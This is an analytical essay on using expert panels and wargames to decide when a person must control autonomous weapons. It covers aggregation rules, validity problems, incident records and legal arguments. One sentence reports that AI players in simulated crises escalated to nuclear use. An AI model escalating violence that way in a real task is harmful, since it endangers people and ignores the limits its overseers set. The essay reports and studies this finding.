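The government still has to turn the ratings into a policy. Say that the panel "demands a person" wherever its median is 3 or 4, so that someone must at least approve the final checks. It does so in seven of the sixteen scenarios. Here are three ways to get from there to a rule:

- **Any:** a function stays human everywhere if at least one scenario demands it.
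- **Most:** a function stays human everywhere if more than half the scenarios demand it, and otherwise a machine may perform it.
- **Named conditions:** a function stays human only in the circumstances that the policy lists.

For the third, the policy might require a person "in a town, unless there is a day to decide and there are two deciders". The three rules give different answers:

| Rule | Scenarios in which a person must make or approve the checks | Demands for a person that the rule ignores | Scenarios in which the rule adds a person the panel didn't demand |
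|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Most | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Named conditions | 6 | 1 | 0 |

So the final checks always stay with a person, never have to, or sometimes do, and all three results come from the same ratings.

The *any* rule protects against the worst case, but it gives a lot of weight to a single odd result. Suppose each scenario has a 5 per cent chance of producing a demand by mistake, because of a misread sentence or an unusual panel. With 16 scenarios, the chance of at least one false demand is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. With 81 scenarios, it is about 98 per cent. Under this rule, adding scenarios can lengthen the list of human functions but cannot shorten it.

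The result of the *most* rule depends on which scenarios the designers wrote. Half of these are in towns, but real attacks may not divide that way. The panel demanded a person in six of the eight town scenarios and one of the eight on open ground. If more than 60 per cent of a country's attacks were in towns, and the other factors were evenly spread, most of its attacks would call for a person and the rule would give the opposite result. Even if the scenarios were weighted to match real attacks, a majority of easy cases could outweigh the dangerous ones. In the invented table, the rule lets software make the final checks in a town with two minutes to decide, although the panel demanded a person in all four of those scenarios.

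Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise treaty proposals for similar faults. They consider it too permissive to rely only on human control at the planning stage, as a Dutch proposal did, especially when a weapon operates among civilians. They also consider it too restrictive to apply one standard of control to every autonomous weapon and every use. Naming the conditions avoids both extremes and best fits the panel's answers in this table.

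The condition was bound to fit the table well, though, because it was written with the table in view. A fairer test would be to write it after one exercise and try it on a new panel. The condition also misses one demand, which arose on open ground with a day to decide, one decider, a moving target and no link to the drone. Adding that case would make the rule complete but harder to remember. Soldiers also have to be able to recognise the conditions at the time. A launcher can drive from open ground into a town after the drone has lost its link, and by then nobody can apply the stricter rule.

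The choice between the rules depends on which mistakes are worse. In the table, *any* adds a person in nine scenarios where the panel didn't ask for one, while *most* leaves out a person in seven where it did. If all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad, *any* is the better of the two when leaving out a needed person is more than 9 ÷ 7, or about 1.3, times as bad as adding an unneeded one. Many people would readily agree that it is, since a missing check can kill civilians. But an unneeded check can also do harm if the launcher fires on a village during the delay.

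The organisers should therefore choose the rule, and publish their reasons for it, before anyone sees the ratings. Otherwise an official who wants a machine to make the checks can pick *most*, one who doesn't can pick *any*, and both can claim that the exercise supports them. The organisers should also define in advance what counts as a demand for a person. If "on the loop" also counted, the number of scenarios demanding a person would rise from seven to thirteen, and *most* would then keep the function human.

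## How far the results can be trusted

Choosing the rule in advance stops officials from picking whichever suits them, but the ratings may still be misleading. *Construct validity* is how well an exercise measures what it is meant to measure, *internal validity* is how well it shows what caused the result, and *external validity* is how far the result holds outside the exercise. An exercise can be strong on one and weak on another. Skitka's simulated flights, for example, had stronger internal than external validity.

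### What an "in the loop" answer measures

UNIDIR's scores are reasonable evidence of what the experts preferred, but not of whether a person in that role would really control the attack. For example, an expert may want a person to approve every shot, but that person may simply approve them all.

An expert who chooses "in the loop" could have a good or a bad version of the job in mind. The phrase covers an officer who watches a truck for ten minutes, looks for civilians and asks for another camera angle before deciding, as well as one who reads "launcher, 94%" on a screen and clicks to approve the strike.

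CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, describes how a Patriot air-defence unit in Iraq killed a US Navy pilot on 2 April 2003. The unit's software mistook the pilot's fighter for a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, although information identifying the aircraft as friendly was available. A few seconds later, the system fired automatically. A form that recorded only whether a person had made a decision before the launch would not have shown that the operator had skipped this check.

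Designers can reduce this problem by describing what the person does at each level: how long they have, what evidence they see and whether they can refuse. They can also watch people do the job. Rubel (2006), a former naval aviator who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, doesn't count events that only collect opinions as wargames. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, he repeats the insiders' name for them, BOGSAT, which stands for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

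That is a little unfair to scenario exercises, which can collect good arguments without being presented as games. But Rubel also identifies games about command as a better source of evidence. The fighting is simulated, but the players really send reports, wait for replies and give orders, so researchers can treat their records of this activity as experimental data. An exercise on targeting could work the same way, with officers using a realistic approval screen while researchers record whether they open the video and how long they watch it.

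### What else could have caused the answers

A grid of scenarios like the one in the worked example can separate the effects of different circumstances, but it doesn't stop participants from influencing each other. If a general speaks first and insists on human approval, a captain who disagrees may stay silent.

Influence of this kind makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent answers that a panel is worth:

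effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is the number of people, *m* is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. UNIDIR had 198 experts in six exercises. If the groups were equal, each had 33 people:

| Correlation within a group | Independent answers that 198 experts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
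| 1 | 6 |

Even a weak correlation between the experts' answers cuts the panel's effective sample size by three-quarters. Discussion can cause this correlation, but experts from one region may also share a view before they meet.

The simplest remedy is to collect private answers before the discussion, as in the worked example. Collecting them again afterwards would show how much the discussion changed people's answers. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends designs that identify disagreements between players and preserve them for later research. The Stanford game recorded one answer per team, so a team that split four to two and a unanimous team could look the same in the results.

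The other remedy is to repeat the game. Most wargames are run only once, and Rubel warns against treating their results as statistics, except for simple games that researchers run many times. The Stanford game, with 48 teams and randomly assigned briefings, comes close to this model. An article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security centre, similarly suggests that several games under the same rules might show how factors relate to one another, but large, detailed games are hard to repeat. Researchers who want to know what caused a choice are therefore usually better off with a small game that they can run many times.

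### The pull of the middle options

People sometimes choose an option because it lies between two others. Researchers who study consumer choice call this the *compromise effect*. A restaurant may sell more of its £30 wine after adding one at £60, even though the £30 wine hasn't changed.

Most of UNIDIR's experts chose one of the two middle levels of control, perhaps partly because a middle answer is easy to defend in front of colleagues. Nobody can accuse an expert who gives one of being reckless or of refusing all technology. But the experts may also have chosen these levels on their merits. The answers would look the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart would require changing the answer sheet.

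The organisers could easily reverse the list for half the experts, so that half see "full direct control" at the top and half see "off the loop" there. This would show whether people favour whichever level comes first. It would not detect a preference for compromise, because the middle levels stay in the middle either way.

Removing an option is a better test. Suppose that the organisers randomly divide 200 experts into two equal groups and don't offer "off the loop" to the second group. "On the loop" then becomes the loosest level available, and "in the loop" becomes the only one in the middle. These figures are invented:

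| Level | All four options | Three options, if experts keep their preferences | Three options, if the middle attracts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the loop | 10 | Not offered | Not offered |
| On the loop | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| In the loop | 40 | 40 | 62 |
| Full direct control | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Removing the less popular option, "off the loop", gives people who prefer "on the loop" no reason to change their answer. The ten people who would have chosen "off the loop" must pick another level, most likely the next loosest. The number choosing "on the loop" should therefore rise or stay the same. A clear fall, as in the last column, would mean that some people had earlier chosen it because of its position on the scale.

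With a hundred experts in each group, a fall of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. UNIDIR's 198 experts would have been just enough to detect a fall of that size, if their answers were independent.

### Sponsors and regular guests

Organisers can also influence a result before anyone answers. Rubel saw this happen in 2000, when the Naval War College's annual Global game examined whether networked forces could win by deciding faster. The game's directors pressed the small group of experts playing the national leadership for quick decisions, and the experts made aggressive ones. The commanders struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the report on the game praised the speed of command. Rubel considers that conclusion invalid because no real government would have decided that way.

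An exercise on human control could go wrong in the same way. To test whether waiting for a person's approval takes too long, the organisers have to decide how quickly the higher authority answers. Approval will seem to do little harm if the authority replies in ten seconds, but will seem to give the enemy a large advantage if the reply takes ten minutes.

Changing the organiser doesn't remove the problem. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by the US Congress's audit agency, found that both internal and external providers can be biased. According to Rubel, a sponsor's own staff have budgets and doctrines to defend, and contractors hope for the next contract. He would have the analysis done by an institution whose staff the sponsor can't dismiss, and send the results to the head of the sponsoring organisation before anyone there edits them.

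Repeat participants cause a less obvious distortion. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to findings that came up often. The same senior experts attended many of the games and made similar comments each time, so one person's opinion could count as several findings. Specialists in autonomous weapons are also a small community, and one of SIPRI's participants had co-written the framework the exercise drew on. Anyone comparing exercises should therefore count how many different people made a point rather than how many reports include it.

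### From a calm room to a real strike

Participants in these exercises have usually agreed to come, and they know that nobody will die. They learn from the scenario whether the radio works. In most scenario exercises they also have time to think, and even in a timed game they know roughly when the pressure will end.

The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. Rubel finds that players are more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, partly because no subordinate protests when they put a unit in danger. The game also ends, so players needn't keep anything in reserve for the next day. In Cold War games, players on the American side often left their amphibious ships exposed and lost them. This suggests that players may be too willing to let a machine fire. But experts in a seminar could err the other way, because they lose nothing by insisting on human approval that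 a commander under rocket fire might give up within the hour.

People who attend an exercise about machine errors also expect the machine to make some, so they look for them. An operator who has seen four hundred correct recommendations in a row may not look for them.

Secrecy further limits realism. Officials told GAO that designers without access to the relevant classified data produced less realistic games, which could lead participants to flawed conclusions. SIPRI invented its accuracy figures, which may also be far from those of real weapons.

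Organisers can test some of these assumptions. They can cut the radio link without warning, run the exercise at the end of a night shift, or let several hours pass without a machine error. The officials GAO interviewed also wanted wargames to be part of a series with live exercises and computer models, and stressed that no single wargame should justify a major decision.

More realism can create new problems, as the Naval War College found in its Global 21 game. More than 700 people took part over nine days of 20 hours each, according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. A detailed computer simulation helped determine which ships the two sides could find, fix and track. It made detection more realistic, but it needed exact positions, speeds and times, and someone had to make tactical decisions while it ran. A few players known as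 the Battle Watch made these decisions for commanders who had already written their orders. Analysts then had to work out which decisions came from the commanders and which from the Battle Watch.

That confusion would be serious in an exercise about human control, because the researchers want to measure who decided. Compton and colleagues would use detailed models only where human umpires can't produce a credible answer. In the launcher strike, a model might determine whether the drone's camera could see a school bus behind a barn, but the players would still decide whether to fire with the bus there.

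The staff of Global 21 also tried using AI tools to analyse the game during play. The tools described events well but were unreliable at identifying which ones mattered, partly because different people had recorded the same engagement under different names. Compton and colleagues limit this finding to the tools and data they had, but it is still a reason to be cautious about letting software summarise a panel's discussion, where the most important contribution may be one engineer's objection.

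### What the public can know about recent wars

The natural way to check whether the results hold in practice is to compare the exercises with wars in which armed forces have used decision-support systems. The public evidence for that comparison is uneven.

Some of the evidence comes from governments. CNA cites the US programme Project Maven as an example of using AI to help identify targets in video. The evidence also includes the sworn Pentagon declaration about AI in operations against Iran and a June 2024 statement by the Israeli military about its use of data technologies in processing intelligence. These sources establish that armed forces use such software or are building it. They are much weaker evidence that people check its output properly, since governments have good reason to present their own procedures favourably.

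The most serious claims are press allegations. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* called an Israeli system named Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza". If "directing" is accurate, the people involved had little real control. Blanchard and Bruun cite both the article and the military's statement, and write cautiously of "reported uses". Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the American, Ukrainian and Israeli cases, and warn that it is difficult to tell what part the software played in a particular attack without privileged access.

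For a proper comparison, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations each reviewer received, how long they spent on each one, and how many they rejected. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether wartime reviewers resist bad advice as well as the West Point cadets did or follow it as often as Skitka's students did.

Armed forces could help by recording the same measurements in operations and exercises, and publishing totals that reveal nothing about individual targets. The comparison would still be rough, because most of the scenarios concern a single attack rather than a long list of targets.

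### Looking for problems instead of counting them

Many wargame designers would reply that most of these criticisms miss the purpose of their work. They want to find out what could go wrong, which doesn't require a representative sample. Some people who run games for the Pentagon go furthest, arguing in War on the Rocks that a game was worthwhile if players or sponsors leave better equipped for their jobs, and that "nothing else matters".

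Rubel, more cautiously, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning it can point to possibilities and to likely links between causes and effects. Games are good at exposing flaws in a plan or gaps in a chain of command. For example, a state emergency agency needed only one homeland security game to discover that it had to request federal help formally and could not just wait for it to arrive.

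The reply is a good defence of claims that something *can* happen. One officer in an exercise is enough to show that jamming would make approval by radio impossible, even if the other participants disagree. UNIDIR's discussions produced several findings of this kind. League and Dawson ran only a few simulated crises, but those are enough to show that their AI players can escalate to nuclear use.

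The reply doesn't justify claims about how often something happens or what caused it. Rubel imagines two games in which the enemy sinks several ships of the same new class. The second game was about handling reports, and the umpires chose the losses themselves to give the staff something to report, so the losses from the two games can't be added together as evidence of a weakness in the design. A statement such as "most experts prefer a human in the loop" needs the same care. The reply also doesn't justify UNIDIR's broad conclusion about fully autonomous systems.

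Failing to find a problem is weak evidence too. Suppose a flaw in a rule would come up in 10 per cent of exercises. The chance that it comes up in none of six exercises is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

Finding a problem in a wargame is also useless if the planners won't listen. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy played through its own plan. Rubel thinks the umpires were right to revive a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game, because a lucky dice roll had produced a very improbable hit. Historians often mock the umpires for that decision, but he thinks the real mistake was that the planners ignored someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. A report that gives only the average scores could easily leave out a question like that.

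### What real incidents add

Becca Wasser, then head of the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, told Gordon (*Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, 2023) that game results always need to be supplemented with additional research. For questions of human control, the best available supplement is the record of real mistakes.

CNA used that record to challenge the idea that a person at the trigger will protect civilians. It found that misidentification, in which soldiers attack civilians they believe to be combatants, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In May 2011, for example, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging on a ridge near a position from which the enemy had attacked before. One seemed to be carrying a weapon. The people were actually cutting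 grass with sickles, but the commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others.

An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows how such a mistake can develop over several hours. A drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the same video at another site told the crew that children were present. The troops on the ground had no direct contact with the analysts. They were never told about the children, and the descriptions they heard from the crew were more threatening. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

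CNA uses such cases to argue that human control should cover the whole targeting process. It cites changes that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan made from 2009. Planners studied normal civilian life in an area and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery or bombing. This let people make some of the hard decisions earlier, when they had time to think. The force caused fewer civilian casualties afterwards, with no apparent loss of effectiveness.

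The argument fits Ekelhof's account of targeting, and it exposes a weakness in exercises that begin after someone has approved the target. A scenario with a single well-informed decision-maker could not reproduce the failure in Uruzgan, which arose from how the analysts, the crew and the troops interacted.

Incident data have their own validity problems. If people at the trigger stopped 99 of 100 mistaken attacks, the casualty records would include the one they missed but probably not the 99 they stopped. So the finding that half the casualties came from misidentification is not an error rate, and we can't use it to estimate how many lives the last check saved. Other changes in the war may explain part of the improvement after 2009. People using conventional weapons made most of the mistakes, so the incidents also can't show that a machine would have made fewer.

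The Uruzgan case contains some evidence in favour of a human check at the last moment. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. This was too late for many of the victims, but no earlier stage of the process had stopped the attack. CNA's cases seem to show that a person at the trigger is not enough, but they don't show that the person is unnecessary.

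Designers could use scenarios to test explanations of real incidents, and use those incidents to check whether the scenarios are hard enough. For example, a designer could rebuild the Uruzgan attack with different names and places, let half the teams speak directly to the video analysts, and give the other half only the crew's summary. If the first half called off the attack more often, that would support CNA's explanation in a way the original incident can't. If neither half made the mistake that the real soldiers made, the designer would learn that the exercise was too easy.

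### What a report has to disclose

Other researchers can check for most of these problems only by repeating the exercise, which they often can't do at present. GAO found barriers to sharing wargame data even inside the Pentagon and recommended common standards for reporting it. GAO notes that this recommendation was still open in December 2025. Secrecy explains only some of the difficulty. The US Marine Corps, for instance, planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days of each game.

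A Naval War College report, *Global Title X Series '10*, is a useful model, with separate sections on the game's variables, key terms, limitations and participants. For an exercise on human control, a report should include at least:

- the full text of every scenario and answer sheet, with the order of the options and any changes that the facilitator made during the session
- a definition of each level of control that states what the person sees, how long they have and whether they can refuse
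- the number of participants, their professions and countries, how the organisers chose them, and how many had attended related exercises
- who paid, who wrote the questions, and who could change the report before publication
- each participant's complete set of answers, without names, marked as given before or after discussion
- for games, a timed record of each decision with the player's reason, the outcome and the name or role of whoever recorded it, along with any outcome that the umpires imposed
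- the method for turning answers into conclusions, with the date on which the organisers settled it

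## Whether some functions should stay human in every scenario

Suppose a well-run, fully documented experiment found that software made fewer mistakes than officers in the final checks on every version of the launcher strike. People who accept all its figures could still disagree about whether to hand those checks to the software, because the experiment didn't test whether a machine may ever decide to kill a person. Someone who thinks the law requires only accuracy and care would hand them over, but someone who thinks a machine must never make that decision would refuse.

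Three positions are common in this dispute. The ICRC wants some limits that hold in all circumstances. Others would make human control the default and have governments negotiate the exceptions. Some legal and ethical writers argue that the law requires care in attack but does not specify who or what must select the target.

### Limits that no scenario can lift

The ICRC proposes separate limits on targets and tasks. It would ban autonomous weapons that attack people. On tasks, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a critical account of the ICRC's view, reports that the organisation lets machines do technical work but holds that judging whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

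Neither limit requires a person to select every target. The ICRC would let some autonomous weapons select objects, with restrictions on the type of target, the area, the duration and the situation. The ICRC treats the attack as beginning at activation, as it did in its 2020 framework with SIPRI, so the user would have to assess every strike the weapon might make in that area and time when activating it.

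The limit on tasks also covers software that recommends targets. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a 2019 paper in which the ICRC holds that decision-support systems must enable their users to make the legal judgements themselves.

One ethical argument for the ban on attacking people is about dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, base part of their own proposal on the principle that decisions about people's lives belong to people. Applied to weapons that hunt soldiers, the argument runs roughly like this:

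1. Nobody should die in an attack unless a person capable of moral judgement decided to use force against them.
2. When an autonomous weapon picks a soldier out of its sensor data, no person has made that decision.
3. So autonomous weapons should not attack people.

Neither premise is about accuracy, so no test result can refute the argument. The second premise is more doubtful. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that an autonomous weapon executes a process rather than acting, as a guided missile does, and that the person who launches it makes the decision. That person may not decide about each target individually, but gunners who shell a trench don't decide about each soldier in it either.

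A defender of the ban can reply that the gunners choose a specific trench at a specific moment, while the user of a loitering weapon chooses a target description and leaves open who will match it. This difference is real but one of degree, since sending a loitering weapon over a single trench for two minutes is close to what the gunners do.

The other ethical argument is about responsibility. An autonomous weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a conviction requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander may say that nobody could have foreseen the weapon's behaviour, and the programmer may say that nobody could have foreseen the conditions on the battlefield, so a court might find nobody guilty.

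Jensen answers that no such gap exists, because the rule on precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, applies to everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, including the commanders who send the weapon into battle. He also cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms, partly because the intent that criminal law requires may be missing.

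This reply only partly succeeds. Many people do have duties, but a breach of duty doesn't prove intent, and Dickinson concedes that criminal law may not reach some cases. Armed forces could therefore hold someone to account for a serious wrong even though no one had committed a crime. Whether that justifies a ban depends on how much one values criminal punishment in particular, since people also kill civilians by mistake with ordinary weapons without committing a crime.

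A scenario exercise can't settle these arguments, but it can show what a fixed limit would cost. Wood supplies a useful case. An enemy command centre stands in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and a few dozen more work next door during office hours. The attacker has two weapons:

- **A precision-guided bomb** would probably kill everyone in the building and poses a small risk to the neighbours.
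- **A small autonomous drone with a gun** recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. It would probably kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it might mistake a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

Wood assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, so the bomb would pass that test. But attackers must also minimise civilian harm, and he concludes that the law would require them to use the drone.

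On these figures, banning autonomous weapons that attack people could result in up to seven more civilian deaths. If ten civilians are inside, the bomb kills all ten and the drone might kill only three, but if five are inside, the drone might not save any of them.

The harm the ban does also depends on the attacker having only two weapons to choose from. If the attacker also has a drone with a working video link, and an operator who can tell a broom from a rifle, the ban may do no harm. Organisers who want to test a fixed limit should therefore ask what the attackers would do instead, and include options such as waiting for the offices to empty. If the limit still leads to deaths, its supporters may decide that it is worth keeping, but they will know what harm it does.

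### A human default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers critical of autonomous weapons. They want people to do three things in any attack: catch errors before the weapon breaks the law, remain answerable for the result, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people. They think that no single formula achieves this for every weapon, so they distinguish five levels of control:

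| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing in selecting or attacking | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can stop the attack |
| L5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission, then has no further part |

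L1 and L2 are the default. A government could use a lower level only under an exception that states had agreed on internationally and written as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part would give the required level. They suggest where exceptions might be acceptable:

- **L3 for planned attacks**, because people have already chosen the target.
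- **L3 for targets that turn up during a mission**, if the surroundings are simple and predictable and a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **L4 for defending places or vehicles with people in them**, as Phalanx and Iron Dome do.

A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts strongly against making an exception for it. L5 is never acceptable.

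The proposal therefore contains a fixed limit of its own. Because nobody could intervene after launch, it would forbid the tank-hunting munition that most of SIPRI's participants accepted in an area without civilians. A critic could fairly ask why a 20-minute flight over an empty valley is worse than a long flight supervised by someone watching several screens at once.

A default differs most from a list of bans when governments can't agree. Under a list of bans, states may use any unlisted new weapon that meets the general rules. Under the default, a person must choose each of that weapon's targets until states agree otherwise. If decisions require consensus, one government can block a new ban under the list or a new exception under the default.

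This gives the default an advantage when weapons develop faster than the talks. But governments that want these weapons can also see this and refuse to accept the default. Blocking an exception could also do harm. If one state vetoed the exception for ship defence, a crew under missile attack would have to choose each target by hand.

In the worked example, the rule with named conditions listed when a person had to be involved. This proposal instead lists when a person may step back, so unforeseen cases stay with a person.

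Scenario exercises suit this position because designers can use them to propose exceptions and then test them. A hypothetical rule might let an operator supervise without approving each shot when a weapon is defending a crewed ship on the open sea against missiles. The designers could then add a damaged airliner descending towards the ship, fishing boats under the line of fire, or too many missiles for any supervisor to follow. If the expert panel withdraws its consent when the airliner appears, the rule needs another condition, perhaps one about speed. Since exceptions need international agreement, the panel should include people from governments likely to object.

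The answer sheet would need to separate L2 from L3. UNIDIR's "in the loop" category covers both, so its results can't show whether the experts who chose it were content with this default or wanted an exception to it. The two levels may differ little in practice. If software lists five targets and rates one far above the rest, the person has little more to decide than if the software had offered only that one.

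### The law as a standard of care

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. He wants the "best application possible" of the law, whether or not a human provides it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney saw human control as a useful means of following the law.

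Wood makes a similar point about distinction. The duty to tell soldiers from civilians falls on the person who uses a weapon, and the law has never required a rifle to do it. Commanders should therefore ask whether a particular weapon is suitable for a particular attack, and an unreliable one may still be lawful where no civilians are nearby.

The most detailed version comes from Sari, who divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks:

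- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its situation.
- **Assessing reliability**, or how far to trust that information.
- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the law allows forces to attack.
- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one that the other conclusions describe.

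He applies this to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile radars and dives onto a match. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set how close the match must be. The Harpy gathers some of the information, assesses it against the library and individuates the target.

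Nobody can identify the individual target at launch, because there is not yet a particular radar to confirm. This is the core of Sari's case against the ICRC. He argues that if people must make every legal judgement before activation, they can never fulfil part of their duty, and no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion, so he thinks it should give up the claim that leads to it.

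The ICRC could reasonably reply that a judgement about a whole group can cover each of its members. If reconnaissance has established that the only vehicles on a small island are three enemy launchers, an officer can know that the drone's target will be a launcher without knowing which one. This supports the ICRC's position for short missions in small, well-watched areas, which are roughly the missions its restrictions would allow. Sari could answer that officers will rarely know so much.

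Lawyers also disagree about whether a machine can follow the law's rule on doubt. The rule presumes that people and ordinary civilian objects are civilian in case of doubt, and some lawyers argue that only humans can doubt. Sari replies that a machine follows the rule if it holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if the confidence score is reliable. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that tests have provoked machine-learning systems into serious mistakes that a human operator would easily avoid. Sari would reasonably treat such a system as inadequate, but somebody has to discover the problem before the weapon is in use.

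His reading still demands a good deal from people. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so if people can feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. Sari also argues that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment until the weapon has selected its target. A match with a radar signature doesn't show who lives next door. He sees three ways to deal with this:

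- The weapon can send its information to a person who makes the judgement, which slows the attack.
- It can make the judgement itself, which he reports is beyond current AI.
- It can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful.

Sari's argument weakens Wood's example of the command centre. Wood treats the building as the target, so the civilians with brooms are incidental casualties. Sari applies the duty of verification to the specific person or object the attacker uses force against, so everyone the drone shoots at is a target, and the user knows in advance that some identifications will be wrong. If a video link is available and an operator would see better than the software, Sari's reading would probably require using the operator. Both writers deny that the law always requires people to select targets, but they could disagree about this attack.

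A broader objection to this position is that it mainly describes existing law, which a treaty can change. Even if Article 57 allows machines to select targets, governments may have good reasons to restrict this. Checking each use separately means trusting armed forces to judge their own weapons, often in secret. Jensen relies on national weapons reviews for much of this checking, but admits that states don't always strictly observe the duty to carry them out.

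For people who hold this view, an exercise can check compliance case by case. Sari's four tasks, with proportionality added, would make a good answer sheet. For each task, participants would write down who or what does it, when, and with what evidence. In the launcher strike, the sheet might show that a lawyer had approved launchers as a category, that software had identified the truck, and that nobody had looked at the village since morning, which is a problem whatever one thinks about dignity. The exercise couldn't show that a real weapon complies with the law, because that depends on test results, and the exercise uses accuracy figures that the organisers invented.

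### Where the answers differ

Applying the positions to four cases shows which disagreements an exercise could help with:

| Case | The ICRC's limits | Amoroso and Tamburrini's default | Existing law, on the third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles under supervision | No ban, but limits on use | A likely exception | Lawful with feasible precautions |
| A munition hunts tanks in an empty area without a radio link | No ban on the target, but limits on area, time and situation | Never | Depends on the mission |
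| A munition hunts soldiers in a trench without a radio link | Banned | Never | Depends on the mission |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person can make the legal judgements | Meets the default | Depends on the care taken |

The tank case is probably the most promising for an exercise because much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how long the area will stay empty and what a supervisor would add. In the trench case, better information might change the minds of people who worry about wounded soldiers, but not of those who object on grounds of dignity. SIPRI's even split over that weapon included people with both concerns, which is a good reason to record participants' reasons as well as their votes.

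### Whether the discussion itself favours the weapons

Some opponents of autonomous weapons object to the exercises themselves, because asking how long a weapon may fly implies that some length of flight is acceptable. After a day of adjusting time limits and search areas, participants may come to see the weapon as an ordinary one with a few settings left to agree on. SIPRI itself has recorded the objection that discussing conditions of use normalises weapons that should not exist.

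UNIDIR states that including a use in its catalogue does not mean endorsing it. This fairly describes its intentions, but the objection is about the effect on participants, which a disclaimer may do little to change.

A better reply is that some of these weapons already exist. The Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, and refusing to discuss it won't remove it from ships. This reply is weaker for weapons that target people. Wood notes that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development are for attacking objects, so refusing to discuss terms for those that target people might help keep them rare.

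Exercises can also strengthen the case for a ban. SIPRI's participants unanimously rejected weapons that target civilians who take part in fighting. They could record this because the answer sheet let them mark a weapon as off-limits. An exercise that offers only different levels of control is more open to the objection.

Ney worried about the opposite effect and warned against new principles that stigmatise technologies which could help armed forces follow the law. Opening the day with a film about killer robots could bias the answers as much as opening with a list of settings.

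Organisers could measure the effect. Before anyone mentions conditions, they could privately ask a random half of the participants whether states should ban the weapon, then ask the other half the same question at the end of the day. If far fewer people in the second group wanted a ban, the discussion probably changed their minds. It may have made the weapon familiar or given them good arguments, so the organisers should ask for reasons too. They should also publish how many people declined the invitation and why, because those who think taking part would legitimise the weapon won't appear in either group.
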